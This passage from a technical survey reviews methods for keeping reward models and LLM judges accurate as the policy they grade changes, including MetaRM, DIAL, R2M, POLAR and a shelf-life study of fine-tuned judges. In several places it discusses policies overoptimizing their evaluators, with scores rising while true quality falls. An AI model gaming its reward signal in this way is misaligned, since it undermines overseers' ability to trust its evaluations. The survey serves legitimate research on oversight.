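Widening raises the influence of pair B, which it contradicts, and lowers that of pair A. One update with α = 1, averaged over the two pairs, gives weights of about 0.37 and 1.11 and eliminates the footnoted essay's mistaken lead. An ordinary update from the same pairs would have left a third of that lead. In this example, at least, MetaRM exaggerates the model's current judgments of the new outputs and learns most from the old labels that the exaggerated judgments would violate.

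Without pair B, the anchor fails. Pair A is equally consistent with rewarding footnotes and rewarding soundness, so the update raises both weights to about 0.73, and the mistaken gap grows from 1 to about 1.5. More pairs like A would not change this. The old labels can correct the direction only if some of them separate the features that the new policy has separated. A policy that finds a new way to earn high scores is likely to do so where no such pairs exist.

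The scores may also bunch together for a good reason. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers more alike, and if five answers are nearly the same, their scores should be too. Dou and colleagues' measure of similarity between answers rose from 0.07 for the starting model to 0.47 after ordinary reinforcement learning on the harmlessness data. This measure covers the whole test set, not just answers to one prompt, so it isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the scores bunched together partly because the answers had become more alike.

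### What MetaRM gained

Dou and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta. They alternated between adapting the reward model to the latest policy and training the policy on its scores. After each round, people compared the policy's answers to 100 test prompts with those of the starting model, which had learned only by imitation. The percentages of wins and losses were as follows, with ties making up the rest:

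| Round | Harmlessness, win / lose | Helpfulness, win / lose | Summaries, win / lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 / 20 | 44 / 17 | 54 / 30 |
| 2 | 63 / 9 | 65 / 8 | 57 / 31 |
| 3 | 72 / 6 | 69 / 2 | 63 / 22 |
| 4 | 68 / 5 | 65 / 12 | 77 / 16 |
| 5 | not run | not run | 69 / 19 |

The win rate rose for three or four rounds without new preference labels, then fell in the last round on all three tasks. Each fall is small enough to be chance with 100 prompts, but all three also appeared when GPT-4 served as a second judge. Dou and colleagues conclude that the method has an upper limit that depends on the task. One would expect such a limit if each round of adaptation uses up some of the information the old pairs provide about outputs increasingly unlike them.

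The researchers also compared the MetaRM policy from the best round with policies trained by two standard methods. People preferred it to one trained with ordinary proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for this purpose, by 58% to 18% on harmlessness, 67% to 5% on helpfulness and 54% to 27% on summaries. Against direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, the results were 53% to 33% on harmlessness, 56% to 10% on helpfulness and 66% to 20% on summaries. These large margins somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because the researchers chose the best of several rounds and didn't include a policy that went through the same number of rounds with an unadapted reward model.

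In an out-of-distribution test, the reward model adapted to answers to prompts from two other datasets without using those datasets' labels. The resulting policies won 39% and 40% of comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 18% and 26%, a smaller advantage than before.

None of these figures directly measures whether the adapted reward model ranks new outputs correctly. Dou and colleagues report that its accuracy on held-out pairs from the old data was about the same as with ordinary training, and that its score gaps on new outputs widened. The human judgments of the policy are indirect evidence that the wider gaps mostly favored the better output, since training on gaps that favored the worse output should have made the policy worse.

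### Making old and new outputs look alike

An evaluator might also adapt by learning to ignore whatever distinguishes the new outputs from the old ones. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, build such a method, called DIAL. A language model turns each prompt and answer into an embedding, and two small modules read it. The reward head learns from the old preference pairs in the usual way. The critic head tries to give old outputs high numbers and new outputs low ones, and the best separation it can achieve estimates the distance between the two groups:

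distance = the largest possible value of (average critic number on old outputs − average on new outputs)

Limiting how steeply the critic's outputs can change keeps the gap between its average outputs for old and new answers finite. The largest gap possible under this limit gives the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least total movement needed to turn one collection of points into the other. While the critic learns to tell the two groups apart, the language model learns embeddings that make this harder. If it succeeds, the embeddings of old and new answers mix, and the rule that separates good from bad among the old answers may also work for the new ones.

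Alignment worked best when the change was superficial. Wu and Choudhury trained on English answers from Reddit and tested on machine translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese. Alignment raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1%, about the same as a reward model trained on labels in the new language. This is close to an ideal case, because translation changes the wording but not the content or the verdicts. In a harder test, the evaluator learned from fragments of student arguments and then scored whole essays. Alignment raised its rank correlation with human scores from 0.508 to 0.556, but training on labeled essays gave 0.855.

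Unlabeled outputs can also help an evaluator avoid a bad rule. In an artificial task, the model had to find the odd one out among five foods, and in training four of the five always came from the same category, such as fruit. The rule "not a fruit" then works on all the training examples but fails when the main category is something else. Across 20 combinations of categories, accuracy on new cases was 31.8% with ordinary training and 55.9% with DIAL, compared with 20% for guessing.

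Wu and Choudhury then put DIAL inside a training loop. They trained the policy, a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, on 227 prompts that call for either an answer or a refusal, including borderline ones such as how to kill a Python process. A larger model checked whether the policy had complied or refused, and the result served as the true reward. After each of 20 passes of reinforcement learning, the researchers sampled one new answer per prompt and adapted the reward model to those answers. Averaged over three runs, the true reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model and ended higher on held-out prompts.

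This is direct evidence about new behavior, but the test was very small and mainly required an evaluator to recognize compliance and refusal. The reward model used for comparison received no further training, so part of the benefit could come from the additional passes over the old labels.

### Reading the policy's internal states

MetaRM and DIAL use only the text the policy writes. R2M, a method from Huang and colleagues, also uses the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. Huang and colleagues found that answers with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than answers with different labels, especially in the model's deeper layers. If hidden states reflect answer quality and change as the policy changes, they could keep a reward model up to date.

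A reward model normally condenses a prompt and answer into one list of numbers, which a small scoring head turns into a score. R2M adds a module that takes a weighted average of the policy's hidden states for the same text and blends it into the list. The original list makes up the whole blend at first, and its share falls during training to a minimum of 60% or 70%. After each policy update, R2M treats the highest- and lowest-scored answers to each prompt as a preference pair and trains the new module and the scoring head on it. A second loss term favors scores that distinguish the best of each prompt's answers from the rest. The rest of the reward model stays frozen, so the method adds little computation.

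In the training-loop experiments, two policies learned from 51,200 sampled answers. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares a policy's answers with those of a reference model, corrected for length, were:

| Reward model guiding the policy | Qwen2.5-3B | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| Fixed | 21.9 | 28.4 |
| Further trained on labeled pairs beforehand | 22.8 | 30.5 |
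| Scoring head updated on its own verdicts | 23.2 | 31.0 |
| R2M | 24.8 | 34.5 |

On Reddit summaries, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. Both the hidden states and the module's training mattered. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the LLaMA figure to 25.4%, below the result with a fixed reward model, and adding the states without training the module gave 24.4%.

Surprisingly, R2M's reward model improved by learning from its own judgments. Its accuracy on 1,024 labeled test pairs rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with Qwen's hidden states and 78.6% with LLaMA's, perhaps because both policies had already learned a good deal about human preferences before the experiment and R2M gave the reward model access to that knowledge. That would be useful, but it is different from keeping up with a changing policy, and the test pairs came from a fixed dataset rather than the newly trained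 policy. A fairer test of tracking would compare R2M with a copy that uses the starting policy's hidden states throughout, and measure both on the latest policy's outputs.

Huang and colleagues also prove a bound on the reward model's error:

error with R2M ≤ √(1 − γ) × C + Δ × L

Without the hidden states, the bound is C + Δ × L, where C and L are constants and Δ is how far the policy's outputs have drifted. Using the hidden states improves only the first term and leaves the drift term, Δ × L, unchanged. Nobody can compute γ, which measures how closely the blended features match ideal ones, without knowing which answers are truly better.

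Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, train the reward model on pairs of answers the policy gave to the same prompt before and after an update, treating the newer answer as better. To remove errors, they drop any pair in which the existing reward model strongly prefers the older answer. The method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 23.1% to 54.1%, compared with 47.2% for three rounds of DPO. But the assumption that newer answers are better holds only while training is improving the policy. Once the policy starts to overoptimize, newer answers score higher but are worse, and the filter will tend to keep those pairs because it relies on the same reward model.

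### What unlabeled outputs cannot reveal

A classic result, which Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010, shows what all these methods leave open. It concerns any rule h, drawn from a class of rules that a learner can represent, that learns from one domain and then works in another. For an evaluator, the rules are ways of saying which output is better, the old domain is the labeled pairs and the new domain is pairs from the current policy. In the form that *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) gives,

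error on new(h) ≤ error on old(h) + ½d + λ

The divergence d measures how much the two domains differ, based on how often rules in this class disagree with each other. Each pair of rules has one rate of disagreement on old data and another on new data, and d is twice the largest gap between these rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the combined error on both domains of the best joint rule h*, the rule in the class for which that combined error is lowest.

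The proof takes three steps. If h is wrong on a new pair, then either h* is wrong there too or the two rules disagree, so

error on new(h) ≤ error on new(h*) + disagreement on new(h, h*)

By the definition of d, the two rules can't disagree on new data much more than on old data:

disagreement on new(h, h*) ≤ disagreement on old(h, h*) + ½d

And whenever they disagree on an old pair, at least one of them is wrong:

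disagreement on old(h, h*) ≤ error on old(h) + error on old(h*)

Adding these up gives the bound, with the two errors of h* making up λ.

Old labels are enough to estimate the first term of the bound, and unlabeled outputs are enough to estimate the divergence, but only labels on new outputs give information about λ. For new behavior, λ can be large even though the standard hasn't changed, although researchers often assume it is small. A perfect judge would make no errors on either domain, but h* has to be a rule that the evaluator can represent. If the evaluator's features don't capture whether a cited book exists, no setting of its weights will let it judge both the old essays and the new ones well. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports the corresponding impossibility result, which is that an unchanged standard and a small divergence do not guarantee success, because λ must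 also be small.

Alignment can even make λ larger. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) points out that methods that change the features also implicitly change λ. To make footnoted and unfootnoted essays look alike, a model may discard the details that expose a false footnote. Wu and Choudhury describe a similar failure in their food task. If the old data contain a vegetable among fruits and the new data contain a fruit among vegetables, the model can align the two sets and still learn "not fruit", which is correct on every old example and wrong on every new one.

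DIAL's own guarantee has only two terms, the error on old pairs and a multiple of the Wasserstein distance. The proof leaves out λ by averaging over answers without tracking which one people prefer. That is harmless if small changes to an answer never reverse a preference, but adding one invented source to the better of two answers can make it the worse one while barely changing the distance.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the general reason why using the old data more cleverly does not solve the problem. Two situations can produce identical old data and still require different verdicts on new outputs, so no learner that sees only the old data can guarantee low error in both. Suppose that in the old essays, the sound ones always had footnotes and the unsound ones never did. Then "reward footnotes" and "reward soundness" fit every old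 label equally well. Unlabeled new essays can show that footnotes have become more common, but not which rule people meant.

Unlabeled outputs can still show that a policy's behavior has changed. The same text describes testable learning with distribution shift, in which a learner receives old labeled data and new unlabeled data and must either return an accurate predictor or reject the new sample. An evaluator built this way would adapt to modest changes without new labels and signal that it needed them when the policy had changed too much.

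## The view that broad pretraining makes special training unnecessary

The old essays alone don't determine which rule people meant, but a large language model has also been pretrained on a good part of the internet and many books. It may already be able to recognize an invented source or a weak argument. A few labeled examples, a reference answer (a good output to compare others with), or a written criterion might then be enough to indicate which of these qualities matter. If so, training it on many earlier tasks would add little.

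Ben-David's bound makes the argument more exact through the term λ, which is large when no single rule judges both old and new outputs well. An evaluator with few features may lack such a rule, while one with features for thousands of qualities probably has one and still needs to pick it out from the other rules that fit the old labels. The results on user preferences are at least compatible with this, since Meta Reward Modeling beat a shared reward model by only a small margin.

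### The same argument in image recognition

Researchers in image recognition had this argument several years earlier, over tasks in which a model must learn new categories from a few labeled pictures. In *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a network in the ordinary way, without practice rounds, on all the data meant for meta-learning. They then kept its features and fitted a linear classifier to the few labeled pictures in each new task. This simple baseline outperformed the best few-shot methods of the time.

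*Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019) offers an explanation. It examines whether MAML's inner steps change a network's features a great deal for each new task (rapid learning) or barely change them because they already suit every task (feature reuse). Experiments that froze parts of the network during adaptation strongly favored feature reuse. They led to ANIL, a simplified method that adapts only the last layer and, according to *Meta-ticket* (2022), performs about as well as MAML. If adapting amounts to fitting a last layer on good features, it may not matter much whether those features came from meta-learning or ordinary pretraining.

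Later results were more mixed. *Meta-ticket* also describes BOIL, a method that adapts the feature layers but not the last layer. BOIL beat both MAML and ANIL when the test pictures came from a different dataset than the practice tasks, so reusing features may not be enough after a large shift. *Is Pre-training Truly Better Than Meta-Learning?* (2023) found that which method does better depends on how varied the tasks are. Pretraining won one more comparison than MAML on datasets with low diversity, but MAML won 18 to 6 on datasets with high diversity, although it was harder to train. A company's five past chat models probably learned from much the same text, so they would make a rather uniform set of training tasks, which favors pretraining.

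### Keeping what pretraining learned

The closest equivalent for a reward model is to freeze a language model and train only a small scoring head on its features. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, included this as a baseline. They trained reward models on 400,000 preference pairs, starting from a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and tested them on held-out pairs from the same collection and on two unfamiliar benchmarks. The percentages of pairs ranked correctly were:

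| Reward model | Same collection | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen features, new scoring head | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Average or minimum of three reward models | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| Hidden-state regularization | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

The frozen model did worst everywhere, which counts against the simplest version of the view. At least in a model this small, pretraining didn't represent the relevant qualities in a form that a scoring head could easily use. With a tenth of the training data, however, the frozen model trailed ordinary fine-tuning by less than 2 points on the unfamiliar benchmarks.

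Fine-tuning has a cost of its own. A new scoring head starts with random settings, and the corrections it sends back through the language model early in training can distort features that would have been useful on unfamiliar outputs. Yang and colleagues therefore keep the model's original text-generating head next to the scoring head and train both:

total loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text loss

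text loss = −log σ(β × log π(preferred answer | x))

Here π is the probability that the text-generating head assigns to the answer people preferred, α sets the balance between the two goals, and β is a scaling constant. Both heads use the same hidden states, so changing those states freely to improve scoring would make the model worse at writing good answers.

The text loss has a theoretical motive that bears on new behavior. Yang and colleagues begin with a reward model that must fit its labels while a hostile policy looks for outputs it overrates:

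minimize over reward models: preference loss + γ × the most that any policy can gain

A policy's gain is its average score minus the usual KL penalty, and γ sets how much weight the threat gets. The best policy for a given reward model has a known formula. Under some assumptions, substituting that formula replaces the hostile policy with ordinary text-generation losses. The practical method loosens the link between the two heads, so any guarantee from this derivation doesn't carry over to it.

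Yang and colleagues also tested the finished reward models by optimizing against them, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the judge in place of humans. In one test, each reward model picked the best of up to 405 answers to a prompt. For reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, the judge model's average score rose by about 1.5 with regularization and 0.5 without. In another test, a small policy was trained with PPO. With the ordinary reward models, the judge model's score began to fall early on while the reward model's own score kept rising, whereas with the regularized ones both scores rose together. This is evidence about new behavior, but the PPO run made only one pass through 20,000 prompts, and the judge model was trained on the same collection of preferences that supplied those prompts.

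A more direct way to preserve features is to penalize any change in them. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, call this Representation Anchoring. In their experiments, a small reward model learns from one preference dataset and labels further pairs, and a larger model learns from those imperfect labels. Its loss is

loss on the small model's labels + c × average squared distance between hidden states

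where the distance is between the larger model's hidden states for an answer and those of a frozen copy made before training, and c sets the strength of the anchor. After training, developers discard the copy.

The larger model then judges pairs from other datasets without any further adaptation. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness, the results on two other such datasets were:

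| Training method | Gain over the small model on Anthropic Helpful | Gain on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on its labels | 1.46 points | 4.80 points |
| Ordinary training, stopped early | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| Representation Anchoring | 8.19 | 7.93 |

Every method that kept the model closer to its pretrained state helped, which is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning loses something useful. Across two model families and six datasets, anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. This counts many transfer results twice, because two measures are identical unless the larger model does worse than the small one on its own dataset.

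Anchoring also failed in one case where more pretraining knowledge should have helped. A Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 2.61 points below its small teacher on Anthropic Helpful, and changing the anchor's strength or the layer it applied to didn't fix this. Le and colleagues report that on unfamiliar datasets, anchored models scored an average of 5.45 points below strong models trained on true labels. They attribute only 0.23 of those points to the small teachers' mistakes and the rest to the difficulty of moving from one dataset to another. The datasets differ in prompts, answers and annotators, so the tests mix new behavior with new standards.

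### A few examples without fine-tuning

If a language model already represents the relevant qualities, a few examples might be enough to bring them out without changing its weights at all. Chai, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment*, do this by intervening in attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one part of a text to another. An earlier version, *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025), sets out the procedure:

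1. Turn each labeled example into a question about whether a response meets a criterion. Record the output of every attention head at the end of the question, and average these outputs over the examples.
2. Search for the set of heads whose averages do most to make the model answer a set of labeled questions correctly.
3. For a new response, ask the same question, put the stored averages into the chosen heads, and use the probability that the model answers "Yes" as the score.

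The researchers tested this on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Without examples, the model picked the better response 72.0% of the time. Putting eight examples in the prompt raised this to 74.6%, while fine-tuning on 130 examples instead gave 73.6%. Steering the attention heads gave 76.1% with 12 examples and 77.2% with 130. Twelve examples provided more than three quarters of the gain from 130, as one would expect if they mainly brought out an ability the model already had. But accuracy fell slightly on RewardBench's hardest chat questions, from 58.6% to 57.1%.

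A second benchmark, PreferenceHack, comes closer to new behavior. The researchers took wrong answers and had GPT-4o-mini make them longer, format them as lists or give them a more positive tone, without correcting the mistakes. The evaluator had to prefer the right answer. It received 80 labeled examples of each trick and then judged 920 more pairs. The percentages it judged correctly were:

| Trick | Qwen2.5-VL, no examples | Eight examples in the prompt | Activation Reward Model |
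|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 1.4 | 8.7 | 78.4 |
| Formatted as a list | 41.6 | 47.4 | 68.3 |
| More positive | 88.7 | 87.3 | 96.7 |

This resembles the problem of the footnoted essays, since the standard is unchanged but the wrong answers now have a misleading feature. Without examples, the model almost always chose the longer, wrong answer, so broad pretraining alone did not prevent the problem. Eighty examples corrected most of these errors.

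But only the wrong answers were lengthened, so an evaluator could do well by learning to distrust length, without getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A fair test would also include pairs in which the right answer is longer. The examples also used the same trick as the test, so somebody had to notice the trick and label 80 cases of it first. According to the 2025 version, few-shot methods should work best on narrow, well-defined tasks like this, because a few examples can't represent a subject as varied as mathematics.

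### A reference answer in place of labels

A reference answer can carry more information than a label because it shows what a good output looks like for that prompt. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a reward model around this idea in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. (Dou also led the work on MetaRM.) Their method, POLAR, gives reward models their own pretraining stage, in which they learn to tell whether two outputs came from the same policy.

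The reasoning starts from the usual KL-penalized training objective, with π₁ as the starting policy. For any reward r, the policy π* that does best on this objective satisfies

r(x, y) = β × log[π*(y | x) / π₁(y | x)] + a constant for each prompt

where β is the strength of the penalty. So a reward can be read as a measure of how much likelier the ideal policy is than the starting one to write a given output. A model that is good at detecting differences between policies should then be most of the way to being a reward model, whatever standard people later choose.

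For each prompt, one policy writes two outputs, A₁ and A₂, and another policy writes B. The reward model reads the prompt, a reference and a candidate, and it minimizes

pretraining loss = −log σ(r(x, A₁, A₂) − r(x, A₁, B))

With A₁ as the reference, the evaluator must score a second output from the policy that produced A₁ above an output from a different policy. This requires no human labels, so the dataset can be very large. The 7-billion-parameter version was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 184 policies: 53 base models, 53 chat models and 78 checkpoints of a single model, InternLM3-8B-base.

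Human judgment enters in the second stage. People rank three answers to a prompt, the best one becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second above the third:

fine-tuning loss = −log σ(r(x, best, second) − r(x, best, third))

This stage used 150,000 ranked examples, far more than a few-shot method would. Dou and colleagues contrast that number with tens of millions for other reward models, but they also report that one of the models they tested, Skywork-Reward, was trained on only 80,000 pairs.

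On questions about science, technology, engineering and mathematics, POLAR-7B picked the answer people preferred 81.0% of the time, against 54.8% for the best rival. On creative writing it scored 85.5%, against 57.9%. The tests followed the same format as the fine-tuning, with people's favorite answer as the reference, and the rivals had no training in using one. (Putting the reference in their prompts lowered their average accuracy.) To see where the gains came from, Dou and colleagues removed the parts of the method one at a time. They also trained InternLM3-8B-Instruct on each reward model's scores and averaged its results on 20 benchmarks, on which it had started at 56.5:

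| 7-billion-parameter reward model | Science and mathematics pairs | All pairs | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full POLAR | 81.0 | 76.3 | 63.2 |
| Without the policy-comparison stage | 77.4 | 76.5 | 60.8 |
| Without that stage or references | 54.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 |

Most of the jump on science questions therefore comes from the reference. The pretraining stage made no difference to average accuracy at this size, though it added 1.4 points for the 1.8-billion-parameter version. It mattered more for training the policy, where it added 2.4 points and the reference added 1.0. Copying the references does not explain the policy's improvement, since its average stayed at 56.4 when it learned by imitating them directly.

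Dou and colleagues trained a reward model to compare policies from a pool of 184 and say that this skill generalizes to unseen policies, but they didn't hold any policies out to measure this. The closest they came to a test was using the reward model to train InternLM3-8B-Instruct, which is not in the pool. That model's improvement is encouraging, but the pool contained 78 checkpoints of the base model from the same family, so the reward model had already seen related policies. They also didn't check whether the reward model stayed accurate on the policy's outputs as training went on.

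POLAR's reliance on a reference is the more serious limit. In an example from Dou and colleagues, the question is how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", and the reference is a single sentence that says three. Repeating that sentence scored 0.69, and giving the same answer in slightly different words scored −1.34. A correct answer that first spelled out the word and counted scored −6.48, while a wrong answer scored −9.52. POLAR ranked the answers sensibly, but compared with repeating the reference, showing correct working lowered the score about 70% as much as being wrong.

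The task in a second example was to sum up Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* in one witty sentence. A fresh, accurate joke scored −6.92, while a near-copy of the reference that added magic and dark wizards to the story scored −7.71. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means only a 69% chance that people would prefer the accurate joke.

For a changing policy, this moves the difficulty from labeling outputs to finding references. In the training experiments, stronger models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the references for 1.25 million prompts, so humans didn't have to. That works as long as a better model exists. If the company's sixth model is its best yet, references from the fifth would push it back toward answering like the fifth, and the reward model might give a low score to an unfamiliar but better answer. Dou and colleagues have found early signs that a reference from a different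 prompt with similar reasoning can work. Fewer references would then have to be written, but they would still be no better than the models that wrote them.

### A standard stated in the prompt

The easiest way to convey a standard is to write it down. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested how well evaluators pick up a preference from the wording of a request. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in qualities such as formality, length and technical detail. They then wrote a request to suit each answer. For example, one request is for a precise definition of armed robbery for use in legal documents, and another is for an explanation of the crime for teenagers at a safety workshop. The four answers stay the same while the best one changes with the request, so RMGAP tests whether evaluators can adapt to new standards rather than to new behavior.

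None of the 24 evaluators did well. The best accuracy on pairs was 69.97%, against 50% for guessing, by the 8-billion-parameter reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3. The best accuracy at picking the right answer out of four was 49.27%, against 25% for guessing, by the judge Qwen3-235B. A reward model trained with Yang and colleagues' hidden-state regularization ranked 63.89% of pairs correctly, so protecting pretrained features didn't make it unusually good at following a new standard.

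These scores somewhat understate the case for the view. The requests hint at the preferred style without naming it, and the evaluators received no examples or references. Language models wrote both the requests and the answers, and Zhou and Li report no human score to show how much of the remaining error is avoidable. The evaluators were all open-weight models from 2025 or earlier.

Among judges that ranked all four answers at once, accuracy on pairs rose from 58.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 69.8% for Qwen3-235B, which suggests that better pretraining helps a judge apply a standard it has only read. Zhou and Li conclude that larger models help only a little, because Qwen3-235B beat the best small judge from their main comparison by just 3 points on pairs, but that small judge used a different method, answering yes or no about each answer. Qwen3-235B was also inconsistent. When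 Zhou and Li worded the same request three ways, it gave the same ranking all three times in only 16% of cases, compared with 58% for the best Skywork reward model.

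## The view that each new model needs fresh labels

References, examples and written criteria can all help an evaluator judge unfamiliar outputs, but a developer still needs labels on those outputs to check whether the evaluator's verdicts are right. People who favor refreshing evaluators argue that if the developer must pay for these labels anyway, it might as well train the evaluator on them.

They can also appeal to Ben-David's bound, in which only labels on new outputs give any information about λ. The history teacher's old essays contained no invented sources, so practice with them gives no experience of catching invented sources. Somebody has to look up the footnotes in a sample of the new essays. On this view, developers should plan to retrain an evaluator whenever the policy has changed much.

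### Refresh in practice

*Llama 2* reports collecting comparisons in weekly batches because each improvement to the chat model changed its outputs. It warns that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" unless it is trained on the new ones. The team trained five successive versions of the chat model this way and held out 1,000 examples from each batch of labels as a test set. The reward models were still improving as labels accumulated, so each new batch helped partly by adding more data, not only by adding fresher data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of the same kind. The team trained its reward models on all the preferences collected so far and made the prompts harder as Llama 3 improved.

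Nie and colleagues, whose chat characters at Meta went through 15 versions, measured what happens without a refresh. They tested four reward models on four batches of preferences from late 2024. Each reward model had learned from all the batches up to its own date. The percentages of pairs ranked correctly, for conversations that annotators read afterwards, were:

| Reward model's latest labels | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
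|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 23 | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October 18 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November 18 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December 29 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September model scored 15 points lower on a batch collected less than four weeks later. When annotators chatted with the characters themselves, the reward models correctly ranked 61% to 67% of pairs in the newest batch they had trained on, but 50% to 55% in later batches, little better than guessing. Adding a new batch to the training data restored accuracy and didn't noticeably reduce it on older batches.

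This is the best available evidence for refreshing labels on open-ended conversation, but a changing policy may not be the whole cause. Gradual drift should have made the September model a little less accurate with each batch, whereas its accuracy fell at once and then stayed flat. Nie and colleagues suggest that each batch captured relatively distinct preferences. They kept the annotation guidelines mostly constant, but some of the questions put to annotators changed over the project, and so did the traffic from which the team picked conversations. A refresh may therefore help partly by fitting the evaluator to the peculiarities of the latest batch.

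*Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training open language models, collects no new labels. It scores the policy's new answers with an existing public reward model from the Skywork family. During training, however, the reward model had trouble consistently scoring answers to one dataset's broad and complex instructions.

Other developers update their evaluators without asking people for preferences. The Chinese company Moonshot says on its Kimi website that its K2 model acts as its own critic on open-ended work, and that results from tasks with checkable answers are used to update the critic during training. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trains a critic alongside an AI agent. The critic writes a diagnosis after each attempt, and the agent tries again. These second attempts improved more than attempts made without the critic, and the difference grew late in training. The comparison shows that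 the critic stayed useful, but not how a frozen critic would have done.

Written criteria can go out of date too. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, improve an agent by repeatedly editing its harness, the software that supplies a language model with instructions, tools and memory. As edits fix the most common failures, criteria aimed at those failures stop being informative. In each round, their system analyzes the agent's latest failures and drafts new criteria. A judge that isn't told whether an attempt succeeded then marks each criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable. The system prioritizes criteria that separate successes from failures and sets aside criteria for failures that no longer occur.

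On unseen tasks, agents built on two language models averaged 53.7% and 38.0%, compared with 49.2% and 32.7% for the best rival methods. These figures compare whole methods, so they don't isolate the effect of refreshing the criteria. The system also needs a benchmark to mark each attempt as a success or failure, so it still relies on fresh labels of current behavior, although they take little effort to collect.

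### The shelf-life study

The most careful test of whether judges go out of date is *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The study used weaker language models to represent existing policies and stronger ones to represent future policies. Its main dataset, DeepScaleR, holds about 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers. Each model answered every problem 20 times. The four weak models were right 17% to 26% of the time, and the five strong ones 42% to 50%.

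Every test pair contained one correct and one incorrect response to the same problem. Both came from the same model, so a judge could not succeed by recognizing the better model's style. The labels were objective, so a correct verdict meant the same thing for weak and strong responses. The standard therefore stayed fixed while the behavior changed, which is the case that oversight is concerned with.

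The researchers trained three judges, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, on 70,000 pairs of either weak or strong responses. No judge trained on its own responses. GPT-4o wrote sample explanations and verdicts, which the researchers sorted by whether the verdict was correct. One method trained the judge to imitate the correct samples, another used DPO to train it to favor a correct sample over an incorrect one, and a third combined the two.

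A judge got credit for a pair only if it picked the correct response in both orders of presentation, so flipping a coin each time would score 25%. With "weak-trained" and "strong-trained" for the two kinds of judge, the main measures are

future-proofing = weak-trained judge's accuracy on strong responses − its accuracy on weak responses

refresh advantage = strong-trained judge's accuracy on strong responses − weak-trained judge's accuracy on strong responses

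Two more measures run in the opposite direction. Backward compatibility compares the two judges on weak responses, and compatibility shift is the strong-trained judge's accuracy on weak responses minus its accuracy on strong ones. On problems that the judges had not seen in training, the percentages correct were:

| Judge and recipe | Weak-trained, weak responses | Weak-trained, strong responses | Strong-trained, strong responses | Strong-trained, weak responses |
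|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 46.1 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 44.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 40.9 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.3 | 57.6 |
| Ministral-8B, imitation | 45.9 | 41.9 | 43.9 | 42.6 |
| Ministral-8B, DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 59.2 | 57.2 |
| Ministral-8B, both | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 58.8 |
| Mistral-24B, imitation | 47.5 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 45.9 |
| Mistral-24B, DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 69.7 | 66.3 |
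| Mistral-24B, both | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 | 68.5 |

Every judge trained on weak responses did worse on strong ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Retraining on strong responses always helped, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, with the smallest gains from imitation alone. Singh and colleagues attribute the 7.6-point gain to Mistral-24B with DPO, but in their raw scores that judge gained 4.4 points, and Ministral-8B with the combined recipe gained 7.6. The discrepancy matters because they also conclude that larger judges gain more from retraining when DPO is involved. With DPO alone, Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two small judges, gained the most, at 7.0 points.

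The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across 14 fields. The two judges tested lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong responses and gained 1.3 to 4.4 points from retraining. How fast a judge goes out of date evidently depends on the subject.

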